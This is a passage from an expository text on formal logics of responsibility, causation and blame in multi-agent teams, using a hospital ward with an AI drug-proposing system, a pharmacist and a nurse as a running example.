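Their definition can disagree with that of Baier and colleagues, who let the members of a coalition share what they have observed. Suppose hospital policy makes the pharmacist flag every proposal, safe or not. If the pharmacist and the nurse share their observations, they can guarantee that safe drugs reach the patient and unsafe ones don't, since the pharmacist knows which is which. If each acts only on what they see, they can't, because the nurse sees a flag every time and must either heed them all or ignore them all. A hospital should therefore use Baier and colleagues' definition only if its staff share their observations before the nurse acts.

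The phrase "starting from state q" in the 2019 definition can also give odd results. Suppose that chance has already produced a patient whom drug B would harm. "Always propose drug A" is a uniform strategy that prevents harm from that state, so the AI system counts as forward responsible there even though it cannot tell which patient it has. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) sets out a stricter reading of ATL that avoids this result, because the strategy must succeed on every play that the coalition's members consider possible. The stricter reading seems right for planning a team, since a plan should not depend on a lucky guess.

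### From power to duty

In another of Bulling and Dastani's examples, two drivers will crash if both drive on. A relative of the second driver could prevent the crash by poisoning that driver beforehand. Each of the three can prevent the crash, so all three are weakly responsible for it, even if the relative poisons nobody. Bulling and Dastani accept this result because they intend their notion to have no moral connotation. They also decline to call it forward-looking, because it doesn't require anyone to see to anything. By that standard, what Baier and colleagues call forward responsibility is a precondition of the duty van de Poel meant by the term, and a designer still has to add that duty.

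It is clearer to keep "poison" in the list of actions and state a separate norm against it. Deleting the action would avoid the verdict about the relative, but it would hide a moral judgement in the description of what people can do.

Duties also matter because people can give up power. Bulling and Dastani mention two parties that are responsible for a law because their joint majority in parliament could block it. Their members could abdicate that responsibility by staying away from the vote. Similarly, a pharmacist who leaves the ward early can't flag anything for the rest of the shift. An account based on power alone gives no grounds for objecting to this, but an obligation to stay until the shift ends does.

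Organisations usually attach such obligations to roles and tasks. Bulling and Dastani describe work by Grossi and colleagues, who use a logic of actions and obligations to define an agent's *task-based responsibility* by the plans that its organisation obliges it to carry out. Someone who uses organisational power to delegate a task can remain responsible if the other agent fails at it. In a different logic, which Bulling and Dastani attribute to Mastop, an agent is responsible for a property if the property holds in every course of events in which that agent does all it is supposed to do. On the ward, neither a pharmacist who must flag unsafe drugs nor a nurse who must heed flags is responsible for "no harm" in this sense, since the nurse may ignore a flag and the pharmacist may fail to raise one. If both do their duty, however, no harm occurs. Mastop adds fairness conditions, including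 that agents must know their individual norms and be able to obey them.

Some researchers use ability to guide the assignment from the start. Yazdanpanah et al. (2020) propose TasCore, a method that combines strategic reasoning under imperfect information with a notion of task responsibility. It allocates tasks to groups, whereas earlier work allocated them to individuals and assumed that every agent had complete information. Other researchers let agents adjust as they go. In *Towards forward responsibility in BDI agents*, software agents built around beliefs, desires and intentions can share a responsibility, and they raise or lower its priority when too few or too many of them are working on it.

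### A contract logic for two parties

Deontic logic writes O for obligation, F for prohibition (unrelated to the temporal operator F) and P for permission. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) builds a logic of contracts from these operators for two parties that act in step. Each party has a *trace*, a list of the actions it attempts at each step. An action succeeds only if both parties attempt it at the same step, which lets the logic treat cooperation and non-interference in the same way.

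| Norm for party *p* | Satisfied when | Who gets the blame for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| O(*a*): *p* must achieve *a* | Both parties attempt *a* | *p*, if *p* did not attempt *a*; otherwise the other party |
| F(*a*): *p* must not achieve *a* | At least one party does not attempt *a* | *p* |
| P(*a*): *p* may do *a* | Either *p* does not attempt *a*, or both do | The other party, for not cooperating |

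Contracts combine these norms. One part can follow another, repeat, or start only after a certain pattern of events. A *reparation* is a second contract that takes effect if someone violates the first. The semantics defines the exact step at which a pair of traces satisfies or violates a contract. A pair of infinite traces complies if no finite prefix violates the contract.

On the ward, let "stop" be the joint action of stopping an unsafe drug. The pharmacist contributes by flagging the drug and the nurse by heeding the flag. This merges their two turns into one step. The contract obliges the pharmacist to achieve "stop" whenever an unsafe proposal arrives. If the pharmacist flags the drug and the nurse ignores the flag, the nurse is to blame under the rule. If the pharmacist does not flag it, the pharmacist is to blame, whatever the nurse would have done. Placing the obligation on the nurse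 instead changes the result only when neither does their part, in which case the nurse is to blame.

Kharraz and colleagues say that their notion of blame concerns causation, not intention or moral responsibility. Blame is *passive* when a party neglects something it had to do or help with, and *active* when it attempts something forbidden. Both parties can be to blame for violating different norms at the same step.

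Nobody may be to blame, also, if the duties conflict. Suppose a contract requires the nurse to give every patient a drug by noon and forbids giving an unchecked drug. If the check is unfinished at noon, every possible next step violates one of these duties. Under the rule, neither party is then to blame. This seems right, since the fault lies with whoever wrote the duties, who is not a party to the contract.

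The paper's treatment of second chances is more questionable. In its main example, two robots have to lift packages together, and a failed lift creates a new obligation to try again. If robot 0 tries twice and robot 1 refuses twice, robot 1 is to blame. But if robot 1 refuses once and robot 0 then gives up, robot 0 gets all the blame, because blame depends only on the final violation. A nurse who ignored a pharmacist's first flag could escape blame in the same way if the discouraged pharmacist did not send a second. Kharraz and colleagues also define a mistake score that counts each party's violations, including those that someone later repaired, so it can still record the first refusal.

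To check a team against a contract, one describes each party as a *Moore machine*, a finite-state machine whose output (here, the actions the party attempts) depends only on its current state. An algorithm turns the contract into an automaton with a rejecting state for violations and runs it alongside the two machines. The team complies if the combination can never reach the rejecting state. A second version has separate rejecting states for violations by one party, violations by the other, violations by both, and conflicts. The automaton grows linearly with the contract, or exponentially if the contract uses patterns of events.

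As Kharraz and colleagues point out, ATL tests whether a good strategy exists, while the contract check tests how the parties actually behave. If the nurse's machine stops heeding flags after three false alarms, the contract check will detect the violation, while the ATL formula for the pharmacist and the nurse stays true because the nurse could have kept heeding them. The restriction to two parties is inconvenient for the ward, which has three.

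### Checking an assignment of duties

Suppose the hospital wants no patient to come to harm and every patient to get a harmless drug. It obliges the pharmacist to flag unsafe drugs and the nurse to heed flags. A designer can check whether these duties, if everyone fulfils them, ensure each requirement. They ensure that no patient comes to harm, but not that every patient gets a harmless drug, because when the AI system proposes an unsafe drug, the staff withhold it and the patient gets nothing.

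To see who could take on the missing duty, the designer lists the smallest coalitions for each requirement.

| Requirement | Model | Smallest coalitions that can guarantee it | Indispensable members |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Basic | AI; pharmacist and nurse | None |
| A harmless drug | Basic | AI and pharmacist; AI and nurse | AI |
| No harm | Variant | Pharmacist and nurse | Pharmacist, nurse |
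| A harmless drug | Variant | None | – |

Without the AI system, the staff can guarantee safety but not treatment. If software cannot bear duties, the duty to ensure treatment must go to the hospital or the vendor, which would carry it out through the AI system. In the variant, even the whole team cannot guarantee treatment, because the AI system makes its only proposal before it can learn which patient it has. Reassigning duties will not fix this, so the hospital has to change the procedure, for example by adding the briefing.

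The designer should then check that whoever holds each duty can fulfil it. A manager would be wrong to make the nurse alone answerable for preventing harm, because the nurse cannot refuse an unflagged drug and ⟨⟨nurse⟩⟩G ¬harm is therefore false. Letting the nurse refuse unflagged drugs would make the formula true, but the nurse could then guarantee safety only by refusing all of them. Alternatively, the designer can fix the pharmacist's strategy as "flag every unsafe drug". In that model the nurse can prevent harm by heeding flags, and the duty is reasonable as long as the pharmacist follows that strategy.

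The difficulty of such a check depends mostly on whether information is hidden from the agents. Alur and colleagues found that if every agent sees everything, the time needed to check an ATL formula grows linearly with the size of the game and the length of the formula. For agents with hidden information and no memory of the past, Yazdanpanah and colleagues put the problem in a class at least as hard as NP, whose problems have solutions that are quick to verify but may be slow to find. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves that no algorithm can settle every case if information is hidden and agents remember everything they have seen. A single episode like the drug error is easier to check, because Baier and colleagues can check a coalition on a finite tree in polynomial time if its members share their observations. For larger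 models, Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Knapik (2019) offer *STV*, an experimental tool that verifies what agents can achieve with hidden information and constructs strategies for them.

Listing every smallest coalition is harder than checking one, since twenty agents can form about a million coalitions. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) covers a related setting where the "agents" are the individual states of a system. It lists deciding whether a state has any share of forward responsibility as NP-complete.

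Some duties will fail these checks only because of chance. If a correctly chosen drug still harms one patient in ten thousand, no coalition can guarantee every patient a harmless drug, and the only way to guarantee that no harm occurs is to withhold every drug. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) presents a logic for such cases that combines probability, strategic power, time and knowledge, and has an efficient model-checking procedure. The designer can then set a tolerable level of risk instead of requiring a guarantee.

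Finally, a designer can test whether the team can still ensure a requirement φ if one member *i* fails, by checking ⟨⟨everyone except *i*⟩⟩φ. The test is strict because it allows the failed member to do anything, including the worst possible action. A requirement passes for every member if nobody is indispensable to it, so safety passes on the basic ward and treatment fails. The same test works during a shift if the model is updated with evidence. Bulling and Dastani do this by deleting every transition that contradicts what an agent is known to have done. After the pharmacist has let an unsafe drug through, no coalition in the updated model can prevent harm.

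A pass means only that the remaining members *could* cope. If the hospital relies on the AI system and tells the pharmacist not to bother checking, the pharmacist and the nurse still have the power to prevent harm, but nobody will be using it when the AI system fails. The members who serve as backup therefore need their own duties from the beginning.

### Does shared responsibility measure resilience?

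Yazdanpanah and colleagues proposed in 2022 to measure resilience by degrees of responsibility. *Responsibility and blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) had already connected the two. It gives a component a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome would depend on that component. If the outcome already depends on the component, it is critical and has degree 1. If a system must eventually satisfy p, and p is true in three of its states, each of those states has degree 1/3 and the system can survive the failure of any two. Chockler and Halpern conclude that a fault-tolerant system is one in which no component has a high degree of responsibility.

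This works on the basic ward. Suppose the AI system proposes the safe drug, and the pharmacist and the nurse would stop an unsafe one. Harm then requires two failures, one by the AI system and one by a member of staff. Each of the three has degree 1/2, which fits the fact that the ward survives any single failure.

The original reading of the degrees fails if they come from the smallest coalitions that can *guarantee* safety. Baier and colleagues translate the older measure this way, defining an agent's degree as one divided by the size of the smallest responsible coalition it belongs to. The AI system then gets degree 1 because it can prevent harm alone. Someone who read that degree in the original way would mistake the AI system for a single point of failure, even though the ward can manage without it.

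Two further examples from Baier and colleagues show the problem. In the first, ten marksmen form a firing squad, and one unknown member has a live bullet. Only all ten together can guarantee that the prisoner lives, so each has a degree of 1/10. In the second, eleven voters choose between two candidates, and any six can guarantee a victory for the first, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. The marksmen's degrees are lower, but one defector can kill the prisoner, while the first candidate can still win without five of the voters. A low degree here means that an agent needs many others to cooperate, which makes the plan fragile.

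Shares based on each agent's average contribution to possible coalitions do not solve this either, because they can be identical for two groups when only one of them can lose any single member and still succeed. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) describes three people who control railway switches. Alice can keep a train off a closed platform alone, and Bob and Charlie can do it together, so the group can lose any one member. This is the structure of the basic ward. Alice's share is 2/3 and the others have 1/6 each. A coin game in the 2021 paper gives the same three shares, but there no coalition succeeds without the player who has 2/3.

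A better measure counts failures directly. It is the size of the smallest group that includes at least one member of every smallest coalition. If everyone in that group fails, no coalition can guarantee the outcome any more. The size is two for safety on the basic ward, one in the variant, one for the marksmen and six for the voters. Subtracting one gives the number of failures that the team can always survive.

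Even this count can be too optimistic if nobody knows in advance who will fail. For the king with the four visitors the number is two, so whichever leader turns traitor, the other three have a plan that keeps the king alive, but the plan depends on who the traitor is. There are sixteen ways to instruct the four leaders to drop a pill or not, and under each of them the king dies either when everyone obeys or when a particular leader disobeys. On the basic ward, one set of instructions covers the failure of any one agent: propose the safe drug, flag unsafe ones and heed flags.

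Resilience also involves noticing a failure and recovering from it, which counting coalitions does not measure. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a system as resilient only if it meets two conditions, one on what its agents know and one on how they act. In one of its examples, an agent broadcasts new evidence and another revises its beliefs to match. In tests on teams of language-model agents, *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that several existing methods reliably monitored and communicated failures but did not then respond to them successfully. Its own method makes explicit an agent's duties when it delegates a task and when it accepts one. The teams scored 60.4 and 68.5 on two measures when the delegating agent's duties were not made explicit, and 50.4 and 65.0 when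 the accepting agent's were not.

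## After the event: who caused the outcome and who could have prevented it

After a patient has come to harm, an investigator knows which play took place and works backwards to find whose conduct caused the harm or who could have prevented it. These can be different people. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have devised several exact tests. Most of them compare the actual play with one in which somebody acts differently, and they differ mainly in how much of the actual play stays fixed.

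### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In a structural causal model, we check this by changing one variable and solving the model again. Suppose the AI system proposes an unsafe drug, the pharmacist doesn't flag it, and the nurse would have heeded a flag. The AI system's proposal and the pharmacist's silence are both but-for causes of the harm. The nurse's willingness to heed a flag is not a cause, because changing it makes no difference when no flag is raised.

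The but-for test fails when a second process would have produced the same result. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Neither throw is a but-for cause, since the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown.

The traveller with the poisoned and emptied canteen is a similar but older case. In James McLaughlin's original version, as Matthew Talbert recounts it, one enemy secretly empties the traveller's keg and weights it with salt, and another steals it. Hart and Honoré later replaced the salt with poison (Crocker 2016), which affects who counts as a cause of the death. *Probabilistic cause and the thirsty traveler* finds that if the first enemy empties the canteen and the second throws it away, neither act alone is a cause of death but the two together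 are. In the poison version, the traveller dies of thirst without swallowing any poison, and Crocker concludes that the poisoner is liable only for an attempt. The but-for test does not distinguish between the two enemies.

### Actual causation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential alternative in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. On the 2015 definition, X = x is an *actual cause* of an outcome if:

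- X = x and the outcome both occurred.
- There is another value x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ and every variable in W had kept its actual value.
- X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions. (X can stand for several variables at once. Without this condition, someone who dropped a lit cigarette and sneezed would have caused a fire partly by sneezing.)

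If W is empty, this is the but-for test. The stones show what W adds. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their stones hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if it shatters. Then:

- SH = ST.
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH), so Billy's stone hits only if Suzy's has not.
- BS = max(SH, BH).

In fact, both throw, but only Suzy's stone hits the bottle. If we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and suppose that Suzy had not thrown, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. No similar test makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's stone hits the bottle whatever he does. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm that automatically identifies BH as the variable to hold fixed.

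A model that includes only the two throws and the bottle cannot show whether Suzy's or Billy's throw broke it. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* generalizes the point. To show which of two rival causes produced an outcome, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which one it was. Lawyers do something similar when they show that a bullet entered from the left, where one suspect stood, and not from the right.

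The canteen example has the same structure once the model distinguishes death by cyanide from death by thirst. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) analyses Pearl's version, in which chance decides whether the traveller drinks before the second enemy shoots a hole in the canteen. The poisoning is the actual cause of death if the traveller drinks first, and the shot is the actual cause if the canteen empties first. The paper adds that the enemy whose act did not cause the death should still bear some blame.

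*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains that holding selected facts fixed lets us study one causal path by freezing everything off that path, though it concedes that the idea seems somewhat ad hoc at first. The 2001 and 2005 definitions were more permissive because they also allowed W to take values it never had, subject to further restrictions that proved hard to get right. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots another gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots the other gun. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading is a cause of death even though nobody fired the gun A loaded. The 2005 revision removed this result, and it does not arise in the 2015 version.

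Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three definitions, but he knows of no convincing way to show that any of them is the right one.

### The NESS test

Wright, a legal scholar, developed another alternative, the NESS (*necessary element of a sufficient set*) test, from the work of Hart and Honoré. A condition C caused an outcome E if C belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held, and that set was sufficient for E but would not have been without C. If lightning and a dropped match could each have burned down a forest alone, both count as causes, because each is a sufficient set by itself.

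Halpern objects that the test depends on an undefined notion of "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can act. The poisoning and the drinking still seem sufficient for death. Wright answers that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that Pamela dies whether or not that condition holds. He also asks where such additions stop, since the set might also have to include the conditions that she had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote.

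*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) uses structural equations to define sufficiency precisely. A set of conditions is directly sufficient for E if, through E's own equation, it fixes E's value whatever the other variables do. C is a NESS cause of E if a chain of directly sufficient sets leads from C to E and each link is necessary for its set to be sufficient. If the model has a variable for the poison taking effect, Claire's chain breaks there because the poison never took effect. Suzy's chain reaches the broken bottle through her hit, but Billy's stops because he missed.

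But chains also produce some unwanted causes. Suppose Suzy does not throw and Billy breaks the bottle. Because she does not throw, the bottle is still intact when his stone hits it, so her not throwing is a NESS cause of the breakage. Beckers considers this unacceptable and adds the condition that C causes E only if the alternative to C would not have led to E along the same route or part of it. If Suzy had thrown, the bottle would have broken through the variable SH, which is already on the route from her not throwing, so her not throwing is not a cause. When she does throw, the alternative of not throwing would have led to the breakage only through Billy's hit, which is not on the route from her throw, so her throw still counts as a cause.

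### Responsibility in games

Baier and colleagues compare what agents did with what they could have done. They define two kinds of backward responsibility for a bad outcome E after a play has ended in E.

A coalition is *strategically* responsible for the outcome E if, at some point in the play, it had a strategy that was consistent with what had happened so far and would have avoided E on every continuation. The strategy must work from the actual state and from every other state in the same information set. A coalition is *causally* responsible if a different strategy would have avoided E while everyone else kept to their own strategies and chance turned out as it did. Both definitions also require that no smaller part of the coalition meets the condition.

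In the firing squad, the ten marksmen are strategically responsible as a group, but the one with the live bullet is causally responsible alone.

In another of their examples, four bystanders reach an accident one after another. Three victims need help, and each bystander can help one. Bystanders 1 and 3 help, bystanders 2 and 4 walk on, and one victim dies. Only bystander 4 is strategically responsible, because by then one more helper is certain to be enough. Bystander 2 can still hope that bystanders 3 and 4 will both help.

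The causal test can also account for influence. Suppose that only bystander 1 helps, and that bystander 4 would have helped if bystander 3 had. Bystander 3 is then causally responsible alone, because helping would have led bystander 4 to help too. A test that held bystander 4's actual conduct fixed would not show this.

A strategically responsible coalition always contains a causally responsible one, since a plan that succeeds against every response also succeeds against the actual one. Baier and colleagues prove that when they translate a causal model into a game, the causally responsible coalitions are exactly the but-for causes, provided that a cause may consist of several variables. In both the stones and the canteen examples, the two agents are causally responsible together, but neither is alone.

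### One stone-thrower or two?

Baier and colleagues therefore hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible, and argue that this is right. To single out Suzy, Halpern has to consider a situation in which only Billy throws and his stone still misses the bottle. Billy did not choose that miss, which followed from the throws and the laws of physics, and Baier and colleagues want responsibility to depend only on what agents choose. They also point out that the story leaves out whether Billy knew that Suzy had thrown, which a game has to specify. They then replace the children with two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. Physics determines whose bullet arrives first, but they say we would hold both assassins morally and legally responsible.

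A defender of Halpern's view can answer that whether a stone hit is an ordinary factual question that courts hear evidence about. Calling one bullet the cause of death also does not excuse the other assassin, who still attempted murder. Both assassins could deserve equal blame for what they tried to do.

The game-theoretic view has more trouble with a backup who never acts. In an example Beckers takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses nerve. Neither could have saved the victim alone, so the causal test again returns the pair, even though the supervisor never fired. Halpern's definition makes the trainee's shot the cause by holding fixed the fact that the supervisor did not shoot. That fact is an agent's own conduct, so the objection about Billy's stone does not apply. Baier and colleagues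 could reply that someone waiting to commit murder is hardly an innocent bystander, but that reply is less convincing for a nurse who would have ignored a flag but never received one.

### The needless antidote

The stone-throwing example supports Halpern's definition if we want to know what broke the bottle, but the definition has more difficulty with an example about an antidote. An assassin with a lethal poison has a change of heart and does not use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival.

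Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the antidote caused the victim's survival, because the victim would have needed it if there had been poison. It also passes Beckers's versions of the NESS test, since it is sufficient for survival by itself. Under the 2015 definition, the antidote alone is not a cause, but the antidote and the assassin's restraint together are. The causal test in games likewise identifies the bodyguard and the assassin as a pair.

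Halpern explains that the case is awkward because its model has the same equations as the forest fire model. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a dropped match. Any test that uses only the equations therefore has to treat the antidote like the lightning. To separate the two cases, Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A comparison counts only if the imagined situation is at least as normal as the actual one. People do not normally poison coffee, so the comparison with poison and no antidote does not count, and the antidote is no longer even part of a cause.

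In a variant, the assassin is the bodyguard's friend and poisons the coffee only after seeing the bodyguard add the antidote, to make the bodyguard look good. On all three of Halpern and Pearl's definitions, the antidote now causes the survival, since the victim would have died if the coffee had contained the poison but not the antidote. Halpern agrees that this seems unreasonable and again appeals to normality. Baier and colleagues avoid the result without that appeal because their game holds fixed the assassin's strategy rather than the assassin's action. Without the antidote, there would have been no poison and the victim would have survived, so the bodyguard alone is not causally responsible.

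This seems an advantage for teams whose members react to each other, provided we have evidence of how each would have reacted. Mu and Najib also measure responsibility relative to given strategies.

### Making it happen and letting it happen

The tests so far treat doing something the same as failing to prevent it. Logics of agency distinguish the two with the operator "sees to it that", or *stit*. According to *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022), stit theory originated in a series of articles by Belnap, Perloff and Xu.

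The theory represents time as a tree of moments. Several possible histories run through each moment, and an agent's choice narrows them down but may leave more than one. The formula [i stit]φ is true at a moment on a history if φ is true on every history that agent i's choice there leaves open. The operator ◇ means "on some history through this moment", so ◇[i stit]φ means that i has the power to ensure φ.

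Taken literally, this implies that every agent sees to it that two and two are four. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) explains that the *deliberative* stit operator is limited to things that could have been otherwise. It adds the condition that φ is false on at least one history through the moment.

Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, adapt this to agents that each carry out a fixed list of actions:

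- An agent is *actively* responsible for an outcome if its own actions guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did, and some other joint plan would have avoided it.
- An agent is *passively* responsible for an outcome that occurred if, with everyone else's actions fixed, it could have prevented the outcome by acting differently.

Active responsibility corresponds to deliberative stit, and passive responsibility is close to the but-for test applied to one agent. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) later defined both notions for strategies instead of fixed plans. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) similarly distinguishes contributions from omissions, and limits responsibility to agents who could have done otherwise.

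Suzy and Billy are both actively responsible for the broken bottle, since each throw guaranteed that it would break, and neither is passively responsible. The same is true of the traveller's two enemies. This supports Baier and colleagues' equal treatment of the agents, for each agent separately. But the bodyguard is also actively responsible for the victim's survival when there was no poison, because the antidote guaranteed it.

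Neither notion covers every case. If three people push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough, no one alone guaranteed the fall or could have prevented it. Parker and colleagues therefore add *contributive* responsibility, based on the work of Braham and van Hees. An agent is contributively responsible if it belongs to some coalition whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the other members' actions would not have guaranteed it without the agent's. This applies the NESS idea to actions. Each of the three people is contributively responsible because any two of them were enough to push the car off, but one alone was not.

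Parker and colleagues prove that whenever an outcome was not inevitable, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. Everyone's actions together guaranteed the outcome. If we stop holding those actions fixed, one agent at a time, the guarantee must disappear at some point because the outcome was not inevitable. The agent whose action we released at that point is contributively responsible.

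On the ward, whether someone is actively or passively responsible depends on when we assess it. Parker and colleagues assess it from the start of the play and find no one actively responsible for the harm, because the staff could have stopped an unsafe drug and the AI system could have proposed a safe one. A stit formula can instead apply to the moment of choice. Once an unsafe proposal has reached the pharmacist, letting it through guarantees harm, so at that moment the pharmacist sees to it that the patient is harmed, even though we'd ordinarily call this an omission.

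If omissions count as causes, an outcome can also have too many of them. Halpern imagines a hospital with a hundred doctors, one of whom forgets to treat an assigned patient. Any of the other ninety-nine could have treated the patient. To avoid counting them all as causes, the modeler can either leave them out of the model or include the fact that doctors do not normally treat patients assigned to someone else. Either way, the result depends on how duties were divided before the event.

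### The drug error

The basic ward has two bad plays, one in which the nurse ignores a flag and one in which there is no flag. The variant has these two plays for each kind of patient.

| Bad play | Strategically responsible | Causally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: flag ignored | {AI}; {nurse} | {AI}; {nurse} |
| Basic: no flag, nurse would have heeded one | {AI}; {pharmacist, nurse} | {AI}; {pharmacist} |
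| Basic: no flag, nurse would have ignored one | {AI}; {pharmacist, nurse} | {AI}; {pharmacist, nurse} |
| Variant: flag ignored | {nurse} | {AI}; {nurse} |
| Variant: no flag, nurse would have heeded one | {pharmacist, nurse} | {AI}; {pharmacist} |

If the nurse ignored a flag, the AI system had a sure way to prevent the harm at the start of the play, and the nurse had one at the end. The pharmacist had no sure way to prevent it and did the only useful thing available.

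If the pharmacist did not flag the drug, the nurse belongs to a strategically responsible coalition despite having had nothing to decide. The nurse is included because the pharmacist, when deciding whether to flag the drug, could not be sure that the nurse would heed the flag. Membership does not imply that the nurse did anything wrong. The causal test uses information about what the nurse would have done, so if the nurse would have heeded a flag, the pharmacist alone is causally responsible.

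In the variant, the AI system is causally responsible but not strategically responsible. The other drug would have been harmless to the actual patient, but the AI system could not have known that, and strategic responsibility requires a strategy that works throughout the information set.

The nurse who would have ignored a flag is in Billy's position, because the pharmacist's silence caused the harm before the nurse's habit could matter. Halpern's definition can register this if the model separates the two routes to harm. Let U be 1 if the drug goes out unflagged and I be 1 if the nurse ignores a flag:

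- U = 1 − P.
- I = min(1 − U, 1 − N).
- D = max(U, I).

The nurse gives the drug in the same cases as before. When there is no flag, I is 0. If we hold I at 0 and suppose that the pharmacist had flagged the drug, the patient is unharmed. The pharmacist's silence is then an actual cause on its own, and the nurse's habit is not part of any cause.

The result depends on how the builder writes the equations. I = min(P, 1 − N) always gives I the same value as before, since 1 − U equals P. But on a play where the nurse ignores a flag, the flag becomes an actual cause of the harm, because if U is held at 0 and the flag is removed, neither route to harm is open. Halpern discusses a railway case with the same flaw. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track, and the two tracks rejoin before the station. With one choice of variables, flipping the switch causes the train's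 arrival, because without the flip, a train barred from the left-hand track would have used neither track. Taking normality into account rules this out, since a train does not normally vanish from the line. An investigator who found that a pharmacist's warning had caused an injury should likewise first suspect an error in the model.

### From single incidents to the whole plan

The theorem of Baier and colleagues connects these verdicts to planning before the event. In a game with perfect recall, a coalition is forward responsible for a bad outcome if and only if, for every bad play, it contains a coalition strategically responsible for that play, and no smaller coalition meets this condition.

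On the basic ward, {AI} meets this condition because the AI system is strategically responsible on both kinds of bad play. {nurse} covers plays where the flag is ignored, but covering those where it is missing also requires the pharmacist. The smallest coalitions are therefore {AI} and {pharmacist, nurse}, the same ones that planning from the whole tree gives.

One half of the proof is that if a coalition has a strategy that avoids the outcome from the start, it could have used that strategy on any bad play. The other half builds such a strategy by combining strategies that would have prevented the outcome on individual bad plays. Suppose that on every bad play the coalition could at some point still have guaranteed a good outcome. For each bad play, take the first information set where it could do so.

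Perfect recall ensures that no rescue requires an action that another forbids. If one play passed through two of these information sets, the coalition would remember the earlier one on reaching the later one, so every play reaching the later one would have passed through the earlier. The later one would then not be the first chance of rescue on any play. The coalition can therefore combine the rescues into one strategy, beginning each when play reaches its information set. Every play that would have ended badly reaches one of these sets, so no play ends badly under the combined strategy.

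The proof relies on members sharing what they have observed. Otherwise, it could be possible to prevent the outcome in each of two situations, but the member who has to act may be unable to tell which situation they are in. Baier and colleagues give a small game in which the theorem fails for this reason.

The theorem means that a hospital cannot design a safe team from one incident. A review of a single ignored flag would show that the nurse could have prevented the harm, and might lead managers to rely on nurses alone. Managers need to review every way harm can occur, including those that have not occurred yet.

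### Choosing a test

Actual causation, with variables for the mechanism, is the right tool for finding out how a failure came about. Engineers already use it this way. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes an IBM tool that uses the 2005 definition to mark the causes of an error on a record of a failed hardware run. A test based on agents' choices would not work there, because the signals in a circuit are not agents. On the ward, the equivalent record is a log of whether each drug went out unflagged or despite a flag.

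Causal responsibility in games suits a manager who wants to know what change of behaviour would have avoided this accident, because it accounts for how colleagues react to each other. If there is no evidence of how the nurse would have reacted, it is safer to work out the result for both a nurse who heeds flags and one who ignores them, as in the table, and report that the pharmacist's responsibility depends on which kind of nurse this was.

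Strategic responsibility is the better starting point for deciding whether to discipline someone, since it depends only on what the person could have ensured with the information available then. Knowledge and intention raise further questions about blame. The test can be too lenient. A pharmacist who knowingly lets an unsafe drug through is not strategically responsible on their own, because the nurse might have ignored a flag. In a larger team, everyone could point to someone else's possible failure. If the hospital's protocol requires nurses to heed flags, the investigator can model that as the nurse's fixed strategy, which makes the pharmacist strategically responsible on their own.

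Compensation may need a broader test. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If 120 kilograms were needed to kill the fish, both companies are causes. If 50 were enough, the 2015 definition counts them as a cause only together. If 80 were needed, only the larger polluter is a cause, though the law would typically count the smaller one as a contributor. On the older definitions, the smaller company is a cause only if the larger one could have dumped some intermediate amount, which seems a strange basis for liability. Contributive responsibility would also exclude the smaller company, because only the larger company's pollution was enough on its own. A court that wants the smaller polluter to pay needs other grounds, such as the risk it created.

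When two tests give different results for the same agent, the difference can help identify a remedy. In the variant, the AI system is causally but not strategically responsible, so a briefing from the pharmacist would help, but penalising the system or retraining it on the same inputs would not.

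## Deciding who deserves blame or praise

Someone can cause a harm, or fail to use a sure way of preventing it, without deserving blame. Formal accounts of blame therefore start from causation or the power to prevent harm, then add conditions about what the agent knew, what the agent was trying to do, and what the agent would have had to give up to act differently.

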